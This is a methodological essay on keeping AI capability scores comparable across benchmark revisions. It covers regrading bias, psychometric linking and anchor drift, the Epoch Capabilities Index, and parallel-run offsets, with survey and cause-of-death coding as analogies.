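Suppose the laboratory's newest model is scored as solving 80 of its 100 hacking exercises. In 8 of the 20 failures, the model did break in but the script rejected its answer. In 6 of the 80 successes, the model guessed the hidden text without breaking in. The correct score is therefore 82. If the laboratory checks only the failures, it raises the score to 88, and the error in the published score grows from 2 points to 6. Each repair is correct, but the two kinds of error had been partly cancelling out, and the laboratory removed only one of them.

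Regrading only the laboratory's newest model distorts the trend even more. Older models may have lost points to the same faulty script, so correcting only the newest score can add as much as 8 points of apparent progress.

Reviewing only a model's successes biases its score downward, because the review can lower the score but never raise it. A developer that wants a low score for a dangerous ability therefore has a reason to look closely at successes and disqualify the lucky ones. A search for leaked answers, such as Anthropic's check of BrowseComp, is legitimate, but it too looks only at successes. The laboratory should also look for failures that the scorer caused.

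This bias matters less for OpenAI's decision about SWE-bench Verified, because OpenAI used the audit to retire the test rather than rescore it. Finding 82 faulty tasks was enough to show that scores near the top were unreliable, even if the other 362 were sound. Repairing the benchmark would mean checking those 362 as well, though a random sample might be enough. If engineers checked 60 of them at random and found no faults, they could be about 95 per cent confident that fewer than 5 per cent of the 362, or about 18 tasks, were faulty. Faults in that many tasks could move the score by at most 3.6 points.

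Leaked tasks are harder to correct fairly. An old model's result on a task may be valid because its training ended before the answer appeared online, while a newer model's result is not. Removing the task only for the newer model would mean scoring the two models on different tests. The laboratory should remove it for both, even though this discards a valid result for the old model.

### A new scoring rule for ARC-AGI-3

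ARC Prize changed the scoring of ARC-AGI-3 three weeks after publishing the first results. A model scores (h/a)² on each level of a game, up to a cap, where h is the human baseline number of actions for that level and a is the number the model needs.

In *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3*, ARC Prize explains that it changed the baseline from the second-best person on each level to the median person. In at least one level, an unlucky early choice could make the best result impossible, and the old baseline was strict enough for that choice to dominate the score. ARC Prize also raised the cap on each level from 100 to 115 per cent, because a player could beat the baseline easily on every level but one and still score below 100 per cent overall.

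If the second-best person needs 10 actions to complete a level, the median person 15 and the model 60, changing the baseline from the second-best person to the median raises the model's score on that level from 2.8 to 6.3 per cent. Below the cap, the change multiplies every model's score on this level by 2.25, so ARC Prize can restate old results exactly from a record of the models' actions, without running the models again.

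ARC Prize describes the overall effect as a marginal increase of 0.5 percentage points for people and AI. The increase is small on a 100-point scale, but every model scored below 0.5 per cent in March. The March and revised versions of *ARC-AGI-3* report these scores.

| Model | March (%) | Revised (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.37 | 0.40 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.26 | 0.20 |
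| Grok 4.20 | 0.00 | 0.10 |

Gemini led in March, but Opus leads in the revised table. GPT-5.4's score fell, although the new rule can't lower a score for the same sequence of actions, so something else must also have changed, such as the games or the runs. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Toolkit Changelog* (2026) lists new versions of 15 games on the same day as the new rule, but those games are all public, and the scores in the table come from the semi-private set.

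The change was partly a correction, because it reduced the effect of luck. It was also a revision, because a score of 100 per cent now means matching the median person rather than the second-best. Scores under the same rule can still be compared, and the finding that every model was far below human level in March still holds, but the order of the four models does not.

The move from ARC-AGI-2 to ARC-AGI-3 was a replacement. The older test counts solved puzzles, while the newer one measures how efficiently a player learns a game, so their scores can't be compared, according to The Decoder. ARC Prize started a new series and kept a separate competition track for ARC-AGI-2, which will run for the last time in 2026.

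### Broader questions under the same name

A replacement is harder to notice when the metric keeps its name. The US Census Bureau used to ask firms whether they used AI in producing goods or services. In November 2025, it broadened the question to cover any business function. A firm that used a chatbot only to write advertisements could truthfully answer "no" to the old question and "yes" to the new one.

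The results of both questions are called the share of firms using AI, but the new question covers a broader kind of use. The Bureau can't restate its earlier results because the firms never answered the new question. Trends under each wording remain valid, but the change in the figure when the wording switched does not show how fast firms adopted AI. A statistical office can measure the effect of the wording by giving the old version to a random half of firms and the new version to the other half. How long it should do so depends on the size of the effect and the noise in each round.

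Changing the indicators in an index can make it look as if the companies it grades have changed their behaviour. Stanford's Foundation Model Transparency Index grades AI developers on 100 indicators of what they disclose. The average score rose from 37 to 58 between the 2023 and 2024 editions, which used the same indicators. It fell to 40 in the 2025 edition, which changed the indicators and graded some companies for the first time. The 2025 edition presented this fall as a decline in transparency.

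Companies may well have become less open, but the two averages can't show by how much, because the fall also reflects the new indicators and the different group of companies. The earlier rise should also be read with some care, because researchers looked for public information themselves in 2023 but asked developers to submit reports in 2024. Comparisons between companies within one edition are still valid. The safest comparison across editions uses only unchanged indicators and companies that appear in both. The researchers could also restate the 2024 results by grading that year's disclosures on the 2025 indicators, as long as they still have the documents.

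### Conditions for a justified change

Changing an instrument always risks making new results incomparable with old ones, so the laboratory should be able to name the defect that the change will fix. It is not enough for the new test to be newer or harder. ARC Prize could point to a level where luck decided the score, and OpenAI to tests that rejected working code. Naming the defect also helps the laboratory tell whether it is removing an error, and should restate its old results, or redefining its construct, and should start a new series.

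The laboratory should also decide on the change before it sees how the new instrument affects the results. Epoch announced its correction a month before it published the new scores. ARC Prize changed its rule after the March results were out, when it could already calculate each model's score under any rule it was considering. Nothing suggests that it chose the rule to favour a model, and every score stayed below 1 per cent. But if one of those models had been just above a safety threshold, outsiders would have had good reason to question the timing.

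This condition can't require the laboratory to ignore its old results, since a surprising result often reveals a defect. OpenAI, for example, audited SWE-bench Verified because progress on it had slowed. But the laboratory can write down beforehand which faults count, who will judge them and which models it will rescore. It should then apply the repair to all of those models, whether their scores rise or fall.

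Someone also has to measure the instrument effect or at least calculate its maximum size. If the laboratory changes or removes a share c of equally weighted tasks and nothing else, the average score can move by at most 100c points. If it repairs 8 of its 100 exercises and the next model scores 15 points higher than the last, at least 7 of those points can't come from the repair. For FrontierMath, the same limit is 42 points, which is too large to be useful, so Epoch had to test models on the new version. A change of scaffold or judge affects every task, so this calculation puts no useful limit on its effect.

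The laboratory should keep the old tasks, answers, scores and code. It needs them to restate past results, and outsiders need them to check the restatement. A restated figure should appear beside the original, because people may have based decisions on the original. Keeping the old data also lets the laboratory reverse a change that turns out badly. If a laboratory had followed OpenAI's recommendation to switch from SWE-bench Verified to SWE-bench Pro and had deleted its old results, it would have been left with only the SWE-bench Pro series, in which about 30 per cent of the tasks were broken.

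These conditions do not oblige a laboratory to keep using a test it knows is useless. If all the answers leak the week before a release, the laboratory should switch tests immediately, even without time to measure the effect of switching. It can still report what the new model can do, but it has to mark a break in the series.

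## Linking scores from different versions

A laboratory that revises its test can avoid a break in the series by *linking* the two versions, which means converting scores from one scale to the other. School examiners have done this for decades because they need fresh questions every year but must treat each year's candidates alike. Linking is a standard topic in their main handbook, *Educational Measurement* (2026). AI evaluators can use the examiners' research to judge how far to trust a converted score.

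### Four grades of linking

The psychometricians Robert Mislevy and Robert Linn distinguished several grades of linking in the early 1990s, and Holland and Dorans reorganised them in *Linking and Equating* (2006). This table lists the strongest grade first.

| Grade | When it applies | Example from the hacking test |
|---|---|---|
| Equating | Two forms of one test follow the same blueprint and are equally reliable, so their scores are interchangeable | 100 fresh exercises written to the old specification |
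| Calibration | Two tests measure the same construct but differ in reliability or difficulty | A quick version with 20 exercises and the full version with 100 |
| Concordance | Two tests measure similar constructs, and the link matches scores that equal shares of one group reach | The laboratory's exercises and another organisation's |
| Projection | One score merely helps to predict another | A quiz on security knowledge and the hacking exercises |

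The National Academies reserve the word "equating" for test forms that share specifications, testing conditions and purpose, and have about the same difficulty and reliability. A laboratory that changes both its exercises and its scaffold can't claim to have equated the two tests, however good its statistics are. In *Linking Educational Assessments*, Mislevy (1992) cautions against believing that statistical methods can make all tests comparable.

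Choosing the wrong linking method can make a dangerous model look safe. In an invented example, a group of models takes an old and a new test. Each test has an average score of 50 and a standard deviation of 10, and the correlation between the two sets of scores is 0.8. One model scores 70 on the new test, two standard deviations above average. Concordance matches this to the score two standard deviations above average on the old test, which is also 70. Projection predicts the old score by regression, which pulls predictions towards the average, and gives 50 + 0.8 × 20 = 66. If the old safety threshold was 68, the model exceeds it under concordance but not under projection.

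The 66 is the better guess at what this model would score on the old test, while the 70 preserves the model's rank. But a laboratory that projects every new score onto the old scale will systematically understate the scores of its most capable new models relative to old ones.

### The requirements for equating

Holland and Dorans list five requirements that a link must meet to count as equating.

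| Requirement | Meaning | Can an AI test meet it? |
|---|---|---|
| Same construct | Both tests measure the same thing | Yes, if the new tasks follow the old specification. No, if they also demand another ability |
| Equal reliability | Both tests are equally precise | Usually, with enough tasks and runs |
| Symmetry | Converting a score to the other scale and back returns the original score | Yes, because this depends only on the method. Regression fails |
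| Equity | A test-taker has no reason to prefer one version | Only while neither version has leaked and both suit the model's scaffold equally well |
| Population invariance | The same conversion holds for every group of test-takers | At best approximately, because families of models have different strengths |

Dorans and colleagues (2014), in *The Invariance of Latent and Observed Linking Functions*, explain that test versions can meet the first requirement even if their individual questions don't all measure one ability, as long as the total scores measure the same thing. A hacking test can therefore mix attacks on websites with password cracking, provided the new version keeps the same mix.

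Experts disagree about whether test versions must be equally reliable. *Invariant Thinking vs. Invariant Measurement* points out that the psychometrician Frederic Lord did not include equal reliability in his conditions, and calls it more of a convenience than a requirement. But it matters when a decision depends on a threshold. If a model's true level is 47 and the threshold is 50, its score will exceed the threshold by chance about 27 per cent of the time on a test with a standard error of 5 points, and about 7 per cent on a test with a standard error of 2. A developer hoping to stay below the threshold would prefer the more precise test, so unequal reliability also violates equity.

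The Center for Assessment's *A Matter of Indifference* (2019) calls equity a tenet rather than a requirement. According to Brennan, a specialist in educational measurement, how well tests satisfy equity and invariance depends largely on their developers' decisions. A laboratory therefore gains more from writing its new exercises to the old specification than from improving the conversion formula.

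Population invariance is the hardest requirement for an AI series. *Population Invariance and the Equatability of Tests* (Dorans and Holland, 2000) proposes measuring violations by the root-mean-square difference between each group's link and the combined link. Suppose a score of 60 on a new test corresponds to 50 on the old one for a laboratory's own models, but to 58 for models from other developers. With equal weights, the combined link gives 54, and each group's link differs from it by 4 points. If the threshold on the old test is 55, a model that scores 60 on the new test crosses it only under the link for other developers' models.

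School examiners can check a link on the kinds of pupils who will sit the next exam, but AI evaluators have to apply the link to a model that doesn't exist yet and may be trained differently from every model used to build it. Evaluators can at least calculate separate links for older and newer models. If these differ, a link based on past models is unlikely to hold for the next one.

### Placing two tests on one scale

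The simplest item response model describes each task by its difficulty, b, and each system by its ability, θ. The chance that the system solves the task is

P = 1 / (1 + exp(−(θ − b)))

When a system's ability equals a task's difficulty, its chance of success is 50 per cent. A system one log-odds unit above the difficulty succeeds 73 per cent of the time, and a system one unit below succeeds 27 per cent of the time. Because the model gives a separate chance of success for each task, two systems can take different sets of tasks and still have abilities on the same scale, provided that the task difficulties are on one scale too.

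Only the difference between ability and difficulty, θ − b, affects the result, so adding the same number to every θ and b changes nothing. Analysts often set the average difficulty of a test to zero. If a new version has harder tasks, its zero point is different, and an unchanged task appears easier. *Linking and Equating* (2014) compares this shift to switching between Kelvin and Celsius, which doesn't change how cold nitrogen is. Cook and Eignor explain in *IRT Equating Methods* that analysts who estimate two versions separately need to place the estimates on the same scale.

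They can do so with anchor items, tasks that appear unchanged in both versions. Here is an example with three anchors, first when all are sound and then when the solution to the third has leaked.

| Anchor | Old scale | New scale | Shift | New scale, after leak | Shift, after leak |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | −1.0 | −1.6 | 0.6 | −1.6 | 0.6 |
| Second | 0.2 | −0.4 | 0.6 | −0.4 | 0.6 |
| Third | 1.4 | 0.8 | 0.6 | −0.4 | 1.8 |
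| Mean | | | 0.6 | | 1.0 |

With sound anchors, the laboratory adds 0.6 to convert a result from the new scale to the old one, so a system at 1.5 on the new scale is at 2.1 on the old. After the third anchor leaks, more models solve it, so it appears much easier than it is. The mean shift rises to 1.0, and the laboratory wrongly places the same system at 2.5. On a task with a difficulty of 2.1, that error raises the system's predicted success rate from 50 to 60 per cent. The laboratory would report the effect of one leaked task as an increase in ability.

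### Finding anchors that have drifted

An anchor drifts when its difficulty changes relative to the other anchors. Analysts can find drift by comparing each anchor's shift with the median shift. In the example, two anchors shift by 0.6 and the third by 1.8, so the median is 0.6 and the third anchor stands out. The mean is a poor reference because the third anchor pulls it up to 1.0, which makes the two sound anchors look wrong by 0.4 each. Analysts can also recalculate the mean shift with one anchor left out at a time. It falls to 0.6 only when the third anchor is left out.

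The laboratory also needs to know how large a disagreement chance could produce. If an anchor's difficulty is estimated from 25 runs by systems that solve it about half the time, the estimate has a standard error of about 0.4. The shift between two such estimates has a standard error of 0.57, so a drift of 1.2 is only about twice its standard error. With 100 runs on each version, the same drift is more than four times its standard error, but a drift of 0.5 could still go unnoticed.

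To find the cause, AI evaluators can run a stored model again. If the old model now solves the third anchor more often than before, the task or its environment has changed. If the old model performs as before and only newer models find the task easy, a leak is more likely, but the newer models may have improved at the skill the task requires. If they have, removing the anchor would erase some real progress from the series. The laboratory should look for direct signs of a leak, such as a model reciting the solution, and decide in advance on a rule for removing anchors.

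These comparisons fail if all the anchors drift together. If all three had leaked and become 1.2 units easier, they would all show the same shift of 1.8, and the laboratory would place the system at 3.3 instead of 2.1. The laboratory can guard against this by keeping some anchors secret and comparing their shift with that of the exposed ones.

### How the Epoch Capabilities Index joins many benchmarks

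Anchor items only work when two versions share tasks, and most AI benchmarks share none. However, developers and evaluators run the same models on several benchmarks. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain et al., 2025) uses these shared models to link scores. Its method is the basis of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which Epoch AI publishes and updates.

1. **Collecting scores.** The paper uses 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks. Only about 19 per cent of the possible pairs of model and benchmark have a score.
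2. **Making scores comparable in range.** According to Epoch AI's *Included benchmarks*, a score equal to random guessing becomes 0, and the highest score that known errors in the benchmark allow becomes 1. Epoch puts the error rate of the first version of FrontierMath's Tiers 1–3 at 43 per cent, so a raw score of 28.5 per cent counts as 50. If a model has scores at several effort settings, Epoch uses the highest.
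3. **Fitting the curves.** The method finds the capability of every model, C, and the difficulty, D, and slope, α, of every benchmark that together best reproduce the scores:

 score = 1 / (1 + exp(−α(C − D)))

4. **Fixing the scale.** Adding 5 to every capability and difficulty would leave every predicted score unchanged, and so would doubling them all and halving the slopes. Ho and colleagues remove this freedom by giving the benchmark WinoGrande a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. The published index instead sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 130 and GPT-5 to 150.

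The formula is the item response model with a whole benchmark in place of a single task, and a slope for how sharply the benchmark separates models. Epoch AI's *Methodology* compares two benchmarks with the same difficulty, 145.4. A model needs about 13 more ECI points to go from 20 to 80 per cent on ARC-AGI, but about 35 more on WeirdML, which has a shallower slope.

The method can compare two models that were never run on the same benchmark, as a hypothetical example shows. Suppose benchmarks P and Q both have a slope of 0.1. A middle model scores 50 per cent on P and 27 per cent on Q, so Q is 10 points harder than P. An old model scores 27 per cent on P, which puts it 10 points below the middle model. A new model scores 73 per cent on Q, which puts it 10 points above Q's difficulty and 20 above the middle model. The new model is therefore 30 points ahead of the old one.

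The paper uses least squares to find a single best value for each quantity. Epoch AI now uses a Bayesian method that produces a range of plausible values, and it reports their mean with a 90 per cent interval. The two reference models have no interval because their values are fixed by definition, and each other model's interval describes its position relative to those two. For example, Epoch puts OpenAI's o1 at 142.67, with an interval from 140.92 to 143.72. Epoch says the best models have been improving by 14 points a year, so that interval covers more than two months of progress.

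### Why past scores move

Epoch estimates all the values together, so a new result can change the score of a model that nobody has retested. If several models do better than expected on benchmark Q, the method lowers Q's difficulty, which slightly lowers the score of every other model tested on Q. Epoch AI's *FAQ* acknowledges that values may shift slightly for this reason. Ho and colleagues provide an example in their paper, where they repeated their analysis with about 100 earlier scores that they had left out of the main one.

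| Model | Main analysis | With earlier scores added |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (high effort) | 2.65 | 2.61 |
| o3 (high effort) | 2.51 | 2.48 |
| o1 (high effort) | 2.28 | 2.26 |
| GPT-4.5 | 2.09 | 2.08 |
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 1.60 | 1.62 |

The order of the models stays the same, but the distance from GPT-4 to GPT-5 falls from 1.05 to 0.99. A change of this size is small relative to the distance itself, but it could matter to someone comparing two models released a month apart.

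Fixing Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150 can enlarge such changes for models far outside that range. Suppose the fitted capabilities are 2.0 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 2.5 for GPT-5 and 3.0 for a newer model. The newer model's index is 130 + 20 × (3.0 − 2.0) / (2.5 − 2.0) = 170. If later data raise GPT-5's capability to 2.52, GPT-5 stays at 150, but the newer model drops to 168.5 even though it has no new results. Epoch says it may also revisit the two reference points.

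Each update of the index therefore recalculates the whole series. The index also grew from the 41 benchmarks that Epoch AI's *Overview* counted in June 2026 to 59 by September. Readers comparing two values should take both from the same edition. Anyone who bases a decision on the index should keep a dated copy of the data, because a model just below a threshold in one edition may be above it in the next.

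### How well the index has performed

Ho and colleagues tested how well their single number reproduces individual scores. On average, it explained 81 per cent of the variation on benchmarks with more than 40 scores and 71 per cent on those with more than 25. The overall mean squared error was 0.0098, or a typical error of about 10 percentage points. A straight line with a floor and a ceiling fitted about as well as the S-shaped curve, so the results don't depend much on the exact formula.

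They also compared the index with METR's time horizon, the length of task, in human working time, that a model can complete at a given success rate. They fitted the relationship on about 60 per cent of the models and checked it on the rest. The index explained 85 per cent of the variation, compared with a median of 62 per cent for the 18 individual benchmarks with enough data. This was good evidence when the paper came out, because the index did not use time horizons. Epoch has since added them to its list of benchmarks, so a new comparison would be partly circular.

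The trend was fairly robust to the choice of benchmarks. Ho and colleagues dropped random sets of benchmarks 100 times, and the median rate of improvement was 0.54 units a year, close to the 0.55 in the main analysis. The rate was between 0.43 and 0.64 in 95 per cent of cases. They also looked for signs that developers tune their models to popular tests. Estimated capabilities were 0.12 units higher on benchmarks that developers report than on the others, but chance could explain this difference.

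The index is less reliable for detecting a sudden speed-up. In simulations with moderate noise, the method detected a doubling of the pace within two to three months when all models accelerated. But it raised a false alarm in 38 per cent of simulations in which nothing had accelerated. Ho and colleagues recommend treating such a signal as a reason to investigate.

### Abilities that do not rise together

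The index assumes that one number can describe a model. This works reasonably well on average because models that are better at mathematics also tend to be better at coding. But Ho and colleagues found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better on the coding test SWE-bench Verified than its overall capability predicted. Several Claude models did worse than predicted on GeoBench, which uses images, while Gemini models did better.

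People are a clearer exception, because no single scale can represent both their scores and those of many models. Most people score almost perfectly on the ARC-AGI puzzles and near chance on GPQA, a test of advanced science, while many models show the opposite pattern. *A Four Axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* (2026), from the General-Purpose AI Policy Lab, therefore estimates four abilities for each test-taker, including one for abstract puzzles and one for long tasks that require action. Its model predicted left-out scores much better than a version with one ability.

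The drawback of this improvement was that repeated runs of the analysis produced different sets of abilities, because the researchers treated each effort setting as a separate test-taker and had scores for only 6 per cent of the possible pairs. The runs agreed on the abilities only after the researchers assumed that experts are at least as good as generalists and that new releases in a model family tend to improve on earlier ones. Even then, four of the ten runs placed the human groups and 18 older or small models differently.

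The second assumption allows a release to get worse if the data show it, but it is still awkward for a risk series because part of the reported rise would come from the assumption where data are scarce.

### Long chains and thin links

Errors also accumulate when a series passes through several links. If each link has an independent standard error of 0.2 units of log-odds, the standard error after k links is 0.2 × √k, or 0.45 after five revisions. That is about 11 percentage points for a model near 50 per cent. If each link is instead wrong by 0.2 in the same direction, perhaps because one anchor leaks every time, the five errors add up to 1.0, and a model that should score 50 per cent would score 73 per cent. Using more anchors reduces random error but not a shared bias. The laboratory can avoid the chain by running the oldest model it still has on the newest test.

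The ECI uses all its links at once, which averages out some errors, but its oldest and newest models still share few tests. The four-ability study notes that nobody had run its main older question-answering benchmarks on models released after mid-2024. Comparisons between early and recent models therefore depend on the models in between. METR's joined trend line also depends on links between different sets of tasks.

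When few systems connect two benchmarks, one unusual result can shift every comparison that relies on it. In the earlier example, the middle model was the only link between P and Q. If leaked answers had raised its score on Q from 27 to 39 per cent, Q would appear only 4.5 points harder than P, and the new model's lead over the old one would shrink from 30 points to 24.5. Leaked answers that raise a linking model's score can thus hide real progress, whereas the leaked anchor exaggerated it.

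Epoch reduces this problem by requiring at least four usable scores for each model. Its index includes the two versions of FrontierMath as separate benchmarks, but if a model has scores on both, only the version 2 score counts. This removes the direct link between the versions, so Epoch has to connect them through other benchmarks. Anthropic keeps its own version of the index. According to *Epoch AI*, a third-party summary, Anthropic's scores are not directly comparable with Epoch's because too few results connect the two.

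Ho and colleagues describe another limit, which comes from using total scores instead of results on individual questions. If someone split a benchmark into two similar halves, the method would give it twice the weight, even though no question had changed. Using results for each question would solve this problem, but these aren't published for many benchmarks.

### Reading a capability index as a measure of risk

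Epoch AI describes the ECI as a measure of broad capability, similar to an IQ test. Anyone who uses it as a risk metric has to assume that dangerous capabilities rise with general capability. Epoch AI warns that highly specialised models can score low despite being very capable in their own field. A model trained mainly to break into computers could therefore look harmless on the index.

The general index contains almost no cybersecurity tests. Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI* describes a separate Cyber ECI that adds 34 cybersecurity tests. This index can show that a model is unusually good at cyber tasks for its general level, but Epoch warns that it can't show long-term trends within a field. The method scales scores in every field to rise at the same overall pace as the general index, so if cyber ability had grown twice as fast as general ability for three years, the Cyber ECI would not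 show the difference.

The choice of benchmarks also limits what a cyber index covers. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped*, an analysis of Anthropic's Mythos models, combines about fifteen tests into an index. Most of them measure how well a model can build an exploit, the code that takes advantage of a weakness. An attacker must first find the weakness, and a model could get much better at that while its score on such an index barely moved.

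Even a complete cyber index would leave out the conditions that determine whether an ability leads to harm. Two models with the same score pose different risks if one refuses most attack requests and anyone can download and modify the other. Better safeguards can also lower the risk while the index rises. The ECI can help a laboratory decide which models need closer testing, but it can't replace the laboratory's own series of hacking exercises, with scores linked across versions by sound anchors and reported alongside the safeguards in place.

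## Running the old and new methods in parallel

Anchor items can link two tests only if the tests share some tasks. If the laboratory replaces its exercises, scaffold and scorer at once, the old and new methods share only the systems they measure. It can then run both complete methods in parallel on the same systems for a time before retiring the old one. The earlier table of four scores was a small parallel run, but two models are too few to predict how much switching tests would change the next model's score.

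### From paired differences to a conversion

For each system, the laboratory subtracts the old result from the new one. The mean of these differences, called the average offset, estimates the instrument effect across the systems tested. The following example uses six invented models.

| Model | Old method | New method | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 10 | 22 | +12 |
| Second | 20 | 30 | +10 |
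| Third | 35 | 43 | +8 |
| Fourth | 50 | 54 | +4 |
| Fifth | 65 | 67 | +2 |
| Sixth | 80 | 78 | −2 |

The average offset is 5.7 points, so if the laboratory's safety threshold was 80 on the old method, it would become about 86 on the new one. But the sixth model scored 80 on the old method and only 78 on the new one. A model that scores 82 on the new method is therefore probably above the old threshold, even though it falls below the adjusted threshold of 86.

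A single offset is safe only if the differences don't change with the level of risk. To check this, the laboratory can plot each difference against the average of the model's two scores and fit a line. It should not plot the differences against the old score alone, because chance errors that raise a model's old score also lower its difference. The line would then slope downwards even if the true offset were constant.

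If the line is flat, a single offset is enough. If it slopes, the laboratory needs a conversion that depends on the score. If the differences scatter too widely for either to work, no useful conversion exists, and the laboratory should mark a break in the series. It should do this analysis while the old method still works, because it can't collect more pairs afterwards.

### How many systems are enough

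Let s be the standard deviation of the paired differences and d the margin of error that the laboratory wants for the average offset, at 95 per cent confidence. The number of independent systems it needs is about

n ≈ (1.96 s / d)²

For s = 8 points and d = 3 points, the formula gives 27.3, so the laboratory needs about 28 systems. A correction for small samples raises this to 30. Halving the margin to 1.5 points would take about 110 systems.

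Pairing saves a lot of work. If the laboratory tested one group of models with the old method and a different group with the new one, differences between the models would add to the noise. With a standard deviation of 20 points between models, the laboratory would need about 340 models in each group for the same 3-point margin.

Even with a 3-point margin of error, the laboratory can miss a 3-point offset. With 28 systems, the interval around the estimate would exclude zero only about half the time. The laboratory needs about 56 systems for an 80 per cent chance of detecting an offset of that size.

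The laboratory rarely knows s in advance, so it has to estimate s from a pilot. An estimate from ten models is typically off by about a quarter, which can change the required n by half, so it makes sense to recalculate n as results come in.

Repeating runs can partly make up for a shortage of models. Suppose luck gives each score a standard deviation of 5 points. Luck then accounts for 50 of the 8² = 64 variance of a paired difference (25 for each score). The remaining 14 arises because the change of method affects some models more than others. If the laboratory runs each model five times on each method and averages the results, luck adds only 10 to the variance, s falls to 4.9, and the required number of models drops from 28 to about 11 (13 with the small-sample correction). Further runs help less and less, because the laboratory would need six models even if luck had no effect.

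The margin also applies only to the average across many models. With 28 models and s = 8, the laboratory would know the average offset to within 3 points. If it used that offset to predict the next model's score on the old method from a single score on the new one, its margin of error would be about 17 points. To make a decision about a model close to a threshold, the laboratory therefore needs to test that model directly with the method for which it set the threshold.

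### Wide coverage and independent models

The models in a parallel run have to cover the full range of scores that the laboratory wants to convert, including scores near its threshold. If the laboratory had tested only the first three models in the table, it would have found an average offset of 10 points and moved its threshold from 80 to 90. The offsets for those three models are similar, so the margin of error would have been small and the laboratory could not have detected the problem from it.

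A narrow range of model levels also makes a slope hard to detect. Suppose the laboratory tests 28 models whose differences scatter around the line with a standard deviation of 8 points. If the models' levels have a standard deviation of 20 points, the laboratory can estimate the change in offset over a 50-point range with a standard error of about 4 points. If the levels have a standard deviation of only 5 points, the standard error is about 15 points.

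Models from one family count for less than independent ones, because a new scaffold that suits one of them will probably suit its siblings. If the differences within a family have a correlation of ρ and each family has m members, n models are worth only

n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

independent ones. With seven families of four and a correlation of 0.5, 28 models are worth about 11, and the margin grows from 3 points to almost 5. One model at several effort settings is worth even less. The laboratory gains more from adding a new family than from adding another member of a family it has already tested.

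Many laboratories won't have 28 suitable models. They can rerun their own archived models and add open-weight models, which anyone can download and keep. Open-weight models from other developers are independent of the laboratory's own but may respond differently to a scaffold, so the laboratory should check whether the two groups have similar offsets. If only eight independent models are available, the margin is almost 7 points, and the laboratory should publish the wider range with every converted score.

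### A parallel survey that misjudged the effect

The US Current Population Survey (CPS), which produces the monthly unemployment rate, shows that a large and careful parallel run can still mislead. *The CPS after the Redesign* (Polivka and Miller, 1998) explains why the Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) and the Census Bureau replaced the survey's questionnaire in January 1994. The wording dated from 1967, and some of it no longer meant the same thing to respondents. By the late 1980s, for example, most people used "layoff" to mean a permanent loss of work, but the survey meant a temporary one.

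The main survey covered 60,000 households a month. From July 1992 to December 1993, a parallel survey tried the new questionnaire and laptop-based interviews on a separate sample of 12,000. Comparing the two surveys for 1993, BLS estimated that the new method would raise the unemployment rate by 0.45 percentage points, which it rounded to 0.5.

In January 1994, the main survey switched to the new method, and the parallel survey then used the old one until May. The parallel survey still showed the higher rate, though it should have shown the lower one if the new method raised the rate. Something about the parallel survey itself was raising the rate, whichever questionnaire it used.

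The swap let Polivka and Miller separate the two effects. If p is the effect of belonging to the parallel survey and m is the effect of the new method, the gap between the parallel survey and the main one is

before the swap: p + m

after the swap: p − m

Half the sum of the two gaps is p, and half their difference is m. Polivka and Miller fitted a fuller version of this model to 20 months of data, allowing for the overlap between successive monthly samples. They estimated p at 0.41 points and m at 0.079, with a standard error of 0.076, so the new method may have had no effect on the overall rate. Subtracting the original half-point from the 1994 figures would have overstated the fall in unemployment by about 0.4 points.

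The data can't determine every quantity in the model, so this result depends on Polivka and Miller's assumption that each method had the same effect before and after the swap. If instead the parallel survey had no effect of its own and the old method stayed the same, then by the arithmetic above, the new method would have raised the rate by about 0.5 points in 1993 and lowered it by about 0.3 in 1994, which is hard to believe. Tiller and Welch separately estimated the effect of the change from employment data and unemployment insurance claims, and also found it to be about 0.08 points.

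Supervisors suggested that the parallel survey's rate was higher because its interviewers had smaller caseloads, which gave them more time to follow up households that did not respond at first. An AI laboratory could make the same mistake if its regular staff ran the old method while a specialist team ran the new one with more care. It can avoid this by having one team run both methods, or by swapping the teams halfway through. Unlike the survey designers, it can also test the same systems with both methods at the same time.

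The new method also changed some subgroup figures more than the overall figure. It added an estimated 1.9 percentage points to the unemployment rate of men aged 65 or older, which had averaged 3.2 per cent in 1993. It also added an estimated 7.8 percentage points to the share of unemployed people classified as returning to the job market, which had averaged 24.6 per cent that year. A laboratory that publishes separate scores for web attacks and password cracking should therefore estimate an offset for each, even if the total score has hardly changed.

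Polivka and Miller also show that treating related survey records as independent can understate the standard error. For April 1996, standard software that assumed independence gave a standard error of 0.075 percentage points for the unemployment rate. A method that accounted for the sample design gave 0.107, about what independent records would give with half the sample.

### Coding the same deaths twice

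Regrading stored records avoids the problem of separate samples. In 1999, the United States began classifying causes of death under the tenth revision of the International Classification of Diseases, after 20 years with the ninth. Anderson, Miniño and colleagues (2001), in *Comparability of Cause of Death Between ICD–9 and ICD–10*, measured the effect of the change by classifying deaths from 1996 under both revisions. Their preliminary results covered 1,852,671 deaths, about 80 per cent of the year's total. For each cause, they divided the number of deaths assigned to it under the new revision by the number under the old one.

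| Cause of death | Ratio of new to old | Main reason for the change |
|---|---|---|
| Influenza and pneumonia | 0.70 | The new rules more often treat pneumonia as a consequence of another illness |
| Heart disease | 0.99 | Coders look past "cardiac arrest" for a more specific cause |
| Septicaemia | 1.19 | Coders choose it over pneumonia when a certificate lists both, and it now includes septic shock |
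| Alzheimer's disease | 1.55 | It now includes diagnoses such as "Alzheimer's-type dementia" |

Without the ratios, deaths from pneumonia would have appeared to fall by 30 per cent in a single year. CDC, the US public health agency, advises multiplying the 1998 death rate by the ratio before comparing it with the 1999 rate. It warns that the ratio may not suit a particular age group, race or sex. Anderson and colleagues point out that even a ratio of 1 does not show that a cause was unaffected, because deaths moving into a category can balance those moving out.

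The offset can also become outdated. Under the old revision, coders put most of the affected dementia deaths into a separate category, which grew from 11,877 deaths in 1996 to 15,672 in 1998. Recorded Alzheimer's deaths rose much more slowly, from 21,397 to 22,725. Anderson and colleagues therefore estimate that the ratio had reached at least 1.69 by 1998. Applying the 1996 ratio of 1.55 to the 1998 deaths would give about 35,300 instead of 38,400, creating a false rise of almost 9 per cent in 1999.

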